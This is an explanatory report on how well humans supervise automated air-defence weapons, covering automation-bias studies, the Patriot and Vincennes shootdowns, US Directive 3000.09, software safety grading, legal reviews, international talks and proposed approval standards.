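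The risk of a delay depends on the threat. Suppose a cruise missile flies nine metres above the sea at 290 metres a second, towards a ship whose radar is 16 metres up. Because of the Earth's curve, the radar cannot detect the missile until it is about 29 kilometres away, 100 seconds before impact. To hit it 10 kilometres out with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second, the crew has to fire within about 54 seconds. If they take 30 seconds longer, the interceptor meets the missile only 3.5 kilometres from the ship. If it misses, they have 12 seconds to notice and try something else. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors just seconds to decide.

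The Tornado's case was similar, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed soldiers within about a minute. The Vincennes had somewhat more time to wait. The Americans had no firm evidence that Iran's F-14s carried anti-ship missiles, and a pilot would have had to fly much closer than ten miles to drop unguided bombs. In 30 seconds, the airliner would have flown only about three miles closer.

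The number of people at risk also matters. The threshold formula for launching nuclear missiles gives a rough comparison. Suppose that firing would certainly stop a real attack, that a successful attack would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, and that every life counts equally. If the aircraft is either an enemy or an airliner carrying 290 people, the captain should fire only if the chance that it is an enemy is above 89% (290 ÷ 327). If it is either an enemy or a friendly fighter with a crew of two, the threshold is 5% (2 ÷ 39).

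By this measure, a captain under attack may be right to shoot at an aircraft even if it is probably friendly. This explains why navies give orders to fire at unknown aircraft during a raid. It does not excuse the Gettysburg shot, because the formula assumes that no better information can arrive in time. Hodges's crew had evidence that nobody put together, some of it from people who could have spoken directly to the captain.

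A standing order could depend on whether the IFF equipment is working. In the example of a raid, a track that does not reply is an enemy 98% of the time when IFF works and 50% of the time when it does not. A captain who learns that IFF has failed might therefore require a second sign that the track is hostile before firing, such as a missile's radar signal or confirmation from another ship. Under the Patriot rules in 2003, a missing reply counted against the Tornado even though the battery had not loaded all its codes. Checking the IFF equipment at every change of watch would take almost no effort, and the results should go to everyone who can order a shot.

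Requiring permission for every shot, as the US Air Force did with Patriot after the loss of the F/A-18, has a much greater drawback, since it also delays fire at ballistic missiles. A more limited rule could require approval for tracks that might be aircraft and let crews engage ballistic missiles without it. That rule would have required approval for the Vincennes shot, but not for the shot at a false missile in April 2003. It would have protected the Tornado only if Patriot had first classified the track as a possible aircraft.

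Crews can also keep checking after they fire, as a boost-phase defence might. American forces distinguish "cease fire", which lets missiles already in flight continue, from "hold fire", which means the crew should stop them if possible. An interceptor that averages 900 metres a second takes about 20 seconds to reach a target 18 kilometres away, so someone has to notice the mistake and give the order at once. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the battle watch captain did not give that order for almost five minutes.

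## How well people supervise automated weapons

On the night USS Gettysburg fired at its own carrier's jets, several people had information that could have prevented the shots, but nobody intervened in time. Armed forces often respond to worries about automated weapons by promising that a person will supervise them. How much this helps depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person can catch, and psychologists have measured some of this.

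### Four things a supervisor needs

To make a weapon more reliable, a supervisor must notice that the machine may be wrong, have evidence that the machine lacks or has misread, and have both the time to use that evidence and the authority to stop the weapon. Petrov met all four conditions in 1983. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority, but they had only about a minute to act and no access to the wider air picture. In the Gettysburg's group, the people who knew that the jets were friendly did not have the authority to stop firing.

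The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give similar reasons why a person in or on the loop may be unable to intervene. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too much.

A supervisor can stop a mistake only if all four conditions are met, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the supervisor stops only 41% of mistakes (0.8⁴). Giving a crew more time helps little if they have nothing to check the machine against.

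Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 shots, of which 20 are mistakes. Fifteen of the mistakes come from wrong data, such as a false track, and five from faulty processing of good data. Three supervisors would get these results:

| Supervisor | Mistakes stopped | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 995 of the 1,000 shots | At most 5 | At least 15 |
| Checks carefully, using only the machine's data | 4 | 16 |
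| Checks carefully, using a separate source | 16 | 4 |

The first supervisor rejects only five shots, so at least 15 mistakes get through even if all five rejections are right. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a supervisor is careless, because a careful supervisor would also approve nearly every shot from a machine that made one mistake in 1,000. Trainers can tell careful supervisors from careless ones by adding known mistakes to drills and counting how many each supervisor stops.

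The second and third supervisors each catch 80% of the mistakes that their evidence can reveal. The second can detect only the five processing faults, because a false track that the computer accepted also looks real on the screen, and so catches four. The third, who is the only independent check on the machine, has evidence that can reveal all 20 mistakes and so catches 16.

Wood and Rebera describe security software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard and the software rely on the same camera but interpret the video separately, so the guard can correct the software's mistake but not a fault in the camera.

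Careful supervisors also block some correct shots. If the third supervisor wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct shots, he or she prevents 16 mistaken shots but lets 49 real targets escape. This supervision is worthwhile only if a mistaken shot does more than about three times as much harm as a missed target.

### What people miss when a machine is watching

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers also use the term for failing to notice an event because the machine gave no alert. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students for both errors on a simulated flying task. The students kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map.

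Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail and said the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
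| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall score, which is a good reason to use one. But it made them much worse at handling the events the aid got wrong, which are the events a weapon needs a supervisor for. They resisted only about 35% of the wrong instructions, even though the same screen showed accurate evidence. A supervisor who did the same would stop seven of the 20 mistaken shots in the example.

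The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Warning people that a machine is fallible is therefore not enough to make them check it. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors.

The scores also suggest that people would do better without the aid if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The estimate assumes that people would rely on the aid just as much however often it failed. For a weapon, the limit could be much lower, because shooting down an airliner is far worse than pressing the wrong button.

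Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That may only show that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, much as members of the Vincennes crew wrongly remembered that the aircraft was descending.

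### Friend or enemy, with advice from an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment closer to air defence, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

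Participants who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that a participant would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding.

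These percentages measure reliance on the advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, about as many as they would get by guessing, so many of them had good reason to welcome help. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

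Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The civilians did so in 9.0%. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians.

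This is encouraging, but the cadets' training may not explain it. They were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Commanders would want officers to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

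Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The total number of trials is about what one would expect if these trials had been left in.

The researchers describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They did not test what happens when the machine fails to report something, which is when the aid made Skitka's students much less attentive. The survey also took only 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce conditions ten hours into a night watch.

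### Boredom, then a minute of panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked in an email how a Patriot crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email led to an investigation of the two mistaken shootdowns of 2003. Hawley, who worked on the investigation, thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long when nothing unusual happens. Crews become even less vigilant after years of correct operation, because they come to believe that the machine is always right and stop checking it.

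Crews also lose skill when the machine does the ordinary work. After watching for a long time, they are slower to notice that something is wrong and then have to work out what is happening before they can intervene. Hawley expects simulators to help only partly, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to step in.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Hawley thinks it should have increased them, because a supervisor has to understand both the air battle and how the computer reaches its conclusions. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode the crew has selected.

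The training that crews did receive relied on routine drills, and they qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly. The army's own inquiry criticised this approach. Hawley compares such crews to Patriot's software because both handle familiar situations well and unusual ones badly. The comparison suggests a risk of common-cause failure, in which one unforeseen event makes both the software and its supervisors fail.

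Hawley had warned the army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was hardly a neutral investigator. Two accidents are also too few to show how much each weakness contributed. But J. Michael Gilmore, the director of the Pentagon's testing office, later reached a similar view, reporting that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the army's training standard provided.

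Patriot soldiers seem to worry more about not fully understanding the system than about trusting it too much. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. The soldiers ranked incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias second from last. Warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, took automation bias more seriously, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

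The soldiers may be right, or they may find automation bias hard to notice in themselves. The two problems also overlap, because a crew that does not know how Patriot classifies a track has little basis for challenging the result.

### Which remedies work?

Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's next experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second student in each pair helped watch for events while doing arithmetic, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Displaying "verify" with every instruction did not help either, nor did telling students they must check each one.

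Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training. But they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. To notice those, people have to keep watching everything, because the aid has given them no instruction to check.

The army also changed Patriot itself. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept launchers in standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a later setting called Weapon Safe, under which Patriot fires only if an operator explicitly consents. This separates getting ready to fire from firing, which would have addressed the immediate cause of the F/A-18 shootdown. The setting does not give the operator better evidence, so a crew that believes a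 false track may still consent.

Hawley's team also tried deliberate practice, in which experts coach crews through hard cases that stretch their skills. The article calls the results positive but gives no figures. Patriot units could then buy extra training equipment, but the army did little to change how it taught. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs too soon, although becoming competent at this kind of work takes several years.

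Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, tested a computer course that asks soldiers to make decisions in imaginary air battles and compares their answers with experts' answers. Twenty soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on it. Their ratings of their own skills rose significantly in six of 11 areas, including setting priorities and judging an aircraft's intent.

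The ratings did not rise significantly for countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the accidents of 2003. Three of the 20 soldiers said their earlier Patriot training had never covered it. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just finished a course may overrate what they learned. The study shows that soldiers found the training useful, but it does not show whether they would stop more mistaken shots.

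Wood and Rebera put more weight on character and practical judgement, which they think let people recognise important features of a situation that nobody could write into rules. Their argument supports keeping people involved, but they offer no data on how often people with good judgement decide correctly when they have bad information or only a few seconds.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives a machine a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, somewhat as they would a trusted subordinate. The supervisor then does not have to watch every action. However, commanders learn to trust subordinates by seeing them work in many situations, and they may see an air defence system respond to very few real attacks.

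### Are accidents inevitable?

Better training might make accidents less frequent but still too common. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Hawley counts the Patriot shootdowns among such accidents.

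In Perrow's view, safety devices can make things worse because they add parts that can fail. At the Fermi nuclear reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons was circling near the warning radar at Thule so that its crew could confirm the radar was intact if a broken communications link looked like a Soviet attack. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, it could have caused the kind of false alarm the flight was meant to prevent.

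Similarly, the standby setting that commanders chose for Patriot as a precaution after the first shootdown of 2003 helped cause the second.

Sagan later argued that backups can also make people less careful, because each person relies on someone else to catch mistakes. Skitka's results partly fit this argument. Pairs of students did no worse than students working alone, but they did not do measurably better.

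Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin were more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers. They attributed the low accident rates to constant practice, overlapping checks and a willingness to report mistakes. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. Later researchers called these "high-reliability organizations" and described them as constantly wary. Hawley uses the same term and says that Patriot units do not qualify.

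Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow's does not predict how often accidents will happen, so a long safe period can mean that the accident has not happened yet. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know whether the organisations' habits produced those records. Both theories can also be right, since an organisation may cut its accident rate by 90% and still have an accident eventually.

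For automated weapons, the most important difference is how much practice the crews get. Air traffic controllers and carrier deck crews handle real aircraft every day and soon find out whether their decisions were right. They can also delay an aircraft. A missile defence crew may never face a real attack, cannot delay the missile, and has an enemy who is trying to mislead it. Frequent exercises can supply some of the missing practice, but only for situations that the trainers have imagined.

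A sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt a landing, and a similar rule could help in air defence. If anyone in the Gettysburg's group who recognised a friendly jet had been able to halt firing at it, the shootdown might not have happened. In a real raid, a mistaken halt could let a missile through, but limiting the halt to one track for a few seconds would reduce that risk.

### One flaw in every battery

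In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre points out that identical weapons share the same flaws, so many of them can fail in the same way at once. Software makes this a greater danger for automated weapons than for carriers or control towers. Human crews also make mistakes, but these tend to differ from crew to crew.

Suppose an army sends a software update to 50 batteries, and the update labels one type of friendly aircraft as a missile. Each battery meets such an aircraft every ten minutes and fires at it. If headquarters takes 20 minutes to recognise the pattern and stop every battery, they will have fired at 100 friendly aircraft, compared with two if only a single crew had made the same mistake.

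Supervisors in each battery would reduce the damage. If they rejected 35% of the wrong labels, the rate at which Skitka's students resisted wrong instructions, the batteries would fire at 65 friendly aircraft. But if all the crews had learned the same drills and saw the same false label, most of them might approve the same mistake.

Limits on the weapons do not depend on the crew noticing anything. If each battery had to stop after one shot until headquarters had reviewed that shot, the total would be at most 50, but this limit could be disastrous in a large attack. If the army tried the update in five batteries first, the total would be ten. However, a gradual release also delays repairs, and in 1991 the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran one day too late.

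## Rules for approving weapons that can fire without a human decision

In the United States, officials apply a Pentagon policy, a safety standard and the law of war when they decide whether a weapon may fire by itself. None of these sets a figure for how reliable the weapon has to be.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, the physicist who had pointed out that warning sensors might fail together, issued the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 as deputy defense secretary (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense replaced it with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

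The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either one by one or as a specific group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but an operator who tells a weapon to shoot down every bomber of one model has not selected its targets. A missile that finds its target after launch, like the AMRAAM, counts as semi-autonomous if pilots fire it in ways that make it likely that its radar will find only the chosen target.

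The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". A commander could exercise this judgement by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on, and then let it pick its own targets. Many people wrongly believe that the policy bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, points out that it prohibits no type of weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier version, and it is not in the 2023 text either.

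Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator. Its displays must show operators the system's status, which the Gettysburg's watch team did not know when the ship's IFF failed. DOT&E, the testing office that Hegseth cut in 2025, oversees the standards for operational tests.

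The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but gives no number. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon cannot comply by never firing. An under secretary oversees the choice of minimum reliability levels.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the one for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from it:

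- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft by engaging objects (not people) in attacks that are very fast or very large
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review. Exempting systems that defend bases and ships is reasonable in principle, because a crew under missile attack has no time to approve each shot. But the exemption would probably cover Patriot and Aegis, the automated defences with the best-known record of mistakes, including the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through senior review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in urgent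 cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms vague.

Golden Dome's space-based interceptors are harder to classify. If they fired automatically at a missile rising over China, the Pentagon would have to either argue that this was local defence of an installation or submit them for senior review.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a yearly review. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported in late July that the update was still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

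CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. It argues for a wider definition that would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would cover software that finds and identifies targets for people to shoot at. Such software can cause a mistaken shot even when a person gives the order.

Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can change the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement into its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If that clause became law, a defence secretary could not remove the requirement by rewriting the directive, but the word "appropriate" would still be vague.

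### Grading software by the control it has

The directive requires weapons to meet MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety. For hardware, engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and by its probability. The standard does not rely on probability for software, because past records are a poor guide to how often a new program will fail. Engineers instead grade how much control the software has over the hazard, and combine this with severity to get a level from 1 (most critical) to 5:

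| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts alone, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only supplies information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
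| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. At level 1, engineers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Level 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and level 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires no safety work. If a programme skips some of the level 1 work, its manager has to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk.

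The levels specify how thoroughly engineers should look for faults. Because they do not measure how often the finished software will fail, a programme can complete every task at level 1 and still have no estimate of its rate of wrongful shots.

### One ship's gun, from proposal to fielding

Suppose the US Navy wants a new gun to defend ships against missiles and drones. A neural network classifies whatever the gun's radar detects. Like Patriot, the gun has an automatic mode and one in which a sailor must approve each shot, here called consent mode.

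Because of its automatic mode, the gun is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but whether it needs the senior review depends on how the navy intends to use it:

| Intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Defending a crewed ship against missiles and drones, with a sailor supervising | No |
| Defending an uncrewed boat, with a sailor supervising by radio | No |
| Defending an uncrewed boat, and continuing to fire if the radio link fails | Probably, since nobody could then intervene |
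| Firing automatically at enemy swimmers | Yes, because the targets are people |
| Hunting drones along an enemy coast | Yes, because this is not defence of a ship or base |

The navy chooses the first use, so the three senior officials do not have to review the gun. The navy must still document this exemption before development and again before fielding.

Under the safety standard, engineers list the hazards, such as a naval gun shooting down a friendly helicopter, which would be catastrophic. In automatic mode, the gun may fire before a sailor can react, so its software is at level 1. Adding a separate circuit that blocks the gun if a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply arrives makes an accident less likely, but the software stays at level 1 because it still acts alone. In consent mode, where a sailor must approve firing, the software could drop to level 2 if the gun has the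 same circuit and other independent backups.

That lower level assumes that the sailor provides a real check on the software. Because of automation bias, a sailor with two seconds to decide and no other source of information may approve nearly everything the network labels a missile. The standard partly allows for this, because software whose display calls for an immediate, preset response from an operator can count as acting alone. The navy would be wise to do the level 1 work for both modes.

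Even then, analysing the code would reveal little about how the neural network behaves, because that depends on perhaps millions of numbers set by training, which nobody can read as a list of rules. The navy therefore has to rely mostly on tests. By the usual sample-size formula, it would need about 3,000 realistic helicopter approaches without a wrongful shot to claim an error rate below one in 1,000, and retraining the network would weaken that evidence.

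The safety analysis mainly covers accidents the gun might cause, while performance tests usually cover missiles that get past it. Two teams could therefore each approve the gun without anyone weighing wrongful shots against missed missiles, even though changing the network's threshold reduces one and increases the other.

### What the lawyers check

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Weapons that go to the senior review need a preliminary legal review before development and another legal review before fielding.

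Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. The ship's gun easily passes the first two tests. For the third, they need to know how often the network mistakes an airliner or a friendly helicopter for a missile in the places where the navy will use it. They might approve automatic mode in mid-ocean but restrict it in the Persian Gulf, where airliners fly overhead all day. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the context and limits of use usually matter far more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible.

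The law sets no maximum error rate, and one mistaken shot does not make a weapon unlawful. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether two countries have applied the same standard. The American rules also require legal reviews of modifications. If the US Navy retrained a weapon's neural network every month, it would need twelve reviews a year or a rule for deciding which changes are too small to need one.

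Responsibility for mistakes is also disputed. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes the worry that nobody could be guilty of a crime that a machine committed without intent. It notes that a person still chose to switch the weapon on, but that blaming that person may be unfair if the machine behaved unpredictably. A measured error rate would help in assigning blame, because a commander who knew that the gun often misidentified helicopters could not call such an accident unforeseeable.

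### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that their group of experts agreed on a definition in 2026. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

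Lundgren and Wood think this definition is far too broad. Debris from a destroyed missile can kill people on the ground, so a defence that fires only at missiles might count as a lethal autonomous weapon. A definition can also be too narrow. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

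The definition does not require states to do anything, and by the start of November 2026 the talks had not produced a treaty. Countries in the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution to continue work on the subject. Its resolutions do not bind states either.

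Under the experts' negotiating text, states would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. Much of the disagreement is about how much control a person must have over the weapons that remain legal.

### Five standards for approval

Supporters of automation often propose that a weapon should do at least as well as a human crew. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who predicted in 2005 that machines would outperform soldiers because machines are never hungry or afraid and do not forget their orders. To apply this standard, testers would have to measure wrongful shots and missed targets for both machines and crews in the same situations.

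The crews' record is a poor baseline for judging a machine. Patriot's two mistakes in eleven engagements in 2003 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 52%, and almost any machine could match the upper figure. Simulators could provide a better baseline, but testers would need to run about 2,300 encounters with the crews and another 2,300 with the machine to have a good chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one. Many supporters of a ban reject the comparison because they think a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is.

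If regulators set a maximum rate of wrongful engagements, they would not need a human baseline, but they would have to choose the unit, because Patriot's record in 2003 looks much better per sortie than per engagement. The most useful measure is probably wrongful shots per friendly aircraft that comes within range, because it separates the weapon's accuracy from the amount of traffic. If the limit were one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 passes by friendly aircraft without a wrongful shot. Regulators would also need to set a minimum for enemy missiles stopped, since a weapon could otherwise meet the limit by never firing. Commanders may object that one figure cannot suit both a quiet patrol and a raid, and the Pentagon has so far preferred the phrase "acceptable levels" to a number.

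A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the ship's gun, one claim might be that the IFF circuit will block a shot even if the network fails, supported by tests in which the network is made to give wrong answers. Reviewers can then see which assumptions the argument depends on. British military programmes already use safety cases, and the one for the Nimrod patrol aircraft shows their main weakness. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who is independent of the developer and paid to find faults.

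Limits on place, time and target type can reduce accidents even if the weapon is no more accurate. Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode wrongly fires at one in 1,000 friendly aircraft, and 100 pass within range each day. If it stays in automatic mode for a 90-day deployment, it will fire at nine of them on average. If the crew uses automatic mode for only ten hours in total, during raids, about 42 friendly aircraft will pass within range in that time and the average falls to 0.04. To set such limits, the navy has to measure the traffic and check that the weapon operates within them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended limits of this kind since 2021. Commanders dislike them because automatic mode may be off when a surprise attack comes.

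A ban does not depend on a weapon's error rate, but inspectors would have to establish whether a person controls each shot. That would be very difficult for a gun that can fire with or without a human decision, since a sailor can change the mode with a switch and the gun looks the same in both. *Warfare* lists Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea among the countries that did not support an early ban. The Red Cross proposes banning only weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Reliability alone is a strong reason to ban unpredictable weapons. Lundgren and Wood note that systems that keep learning in use almost certainly cannot be tested enough to be fielded, because they continue to change after the tests.

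For a supervised gun on a ship, a safety case combined with limits on use looks more practical than the other standards. Reviewers could include an error rate if testers can measure one, and the limits would give the crew some protection if testers cannot.

### When caution costs lives

People can also die because a defence is slower or less automated. During the 1987 missile attack on the USS Stark, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire. It might have missed, but it could have saved some of the sailors who died.

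Approvers can compare the risk of missing missiles with the risk of shooting down an airliner by estimating the deaths from each. Suppose the new gun stops 90% of missiles in automatic mode but only 70% in consent mode, because sailors sometimes press the button too late. If a ship faces five missiles during a deployment and each hit kills 20 sailors, an average of 10 sailors die with automatic mode and 30 with consent mode. Automatic mode therefore saves 20 sailors on average, but the expected airliner deaths outweigh this if it adds more than about 7 percentage points to the chance of shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board (20 ÷ 290). In peacetime no missiles come, so automatic mode saves nobody and any added risk to airliners is too high.

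Slow approval does similar harm if a war is under way. At these rates, ten ships that each make one deployment while waiting for the gun's automatic mode would lose 200 more sailors than they would with it. The Pentagon makes this kind of argument about counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected a "slow-moving bureaucracy". The department also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command start operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

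A wrongful shot can damage alliances as well as kill people. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy might therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, had a public dispute over who judges a weapon's reliability. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence. But he wrote that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

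The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in using the models for either purpose, but it insisted on being free to use them for anything lawful and argued that a company should not dictate military decisions. When Anthropic did not agree, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

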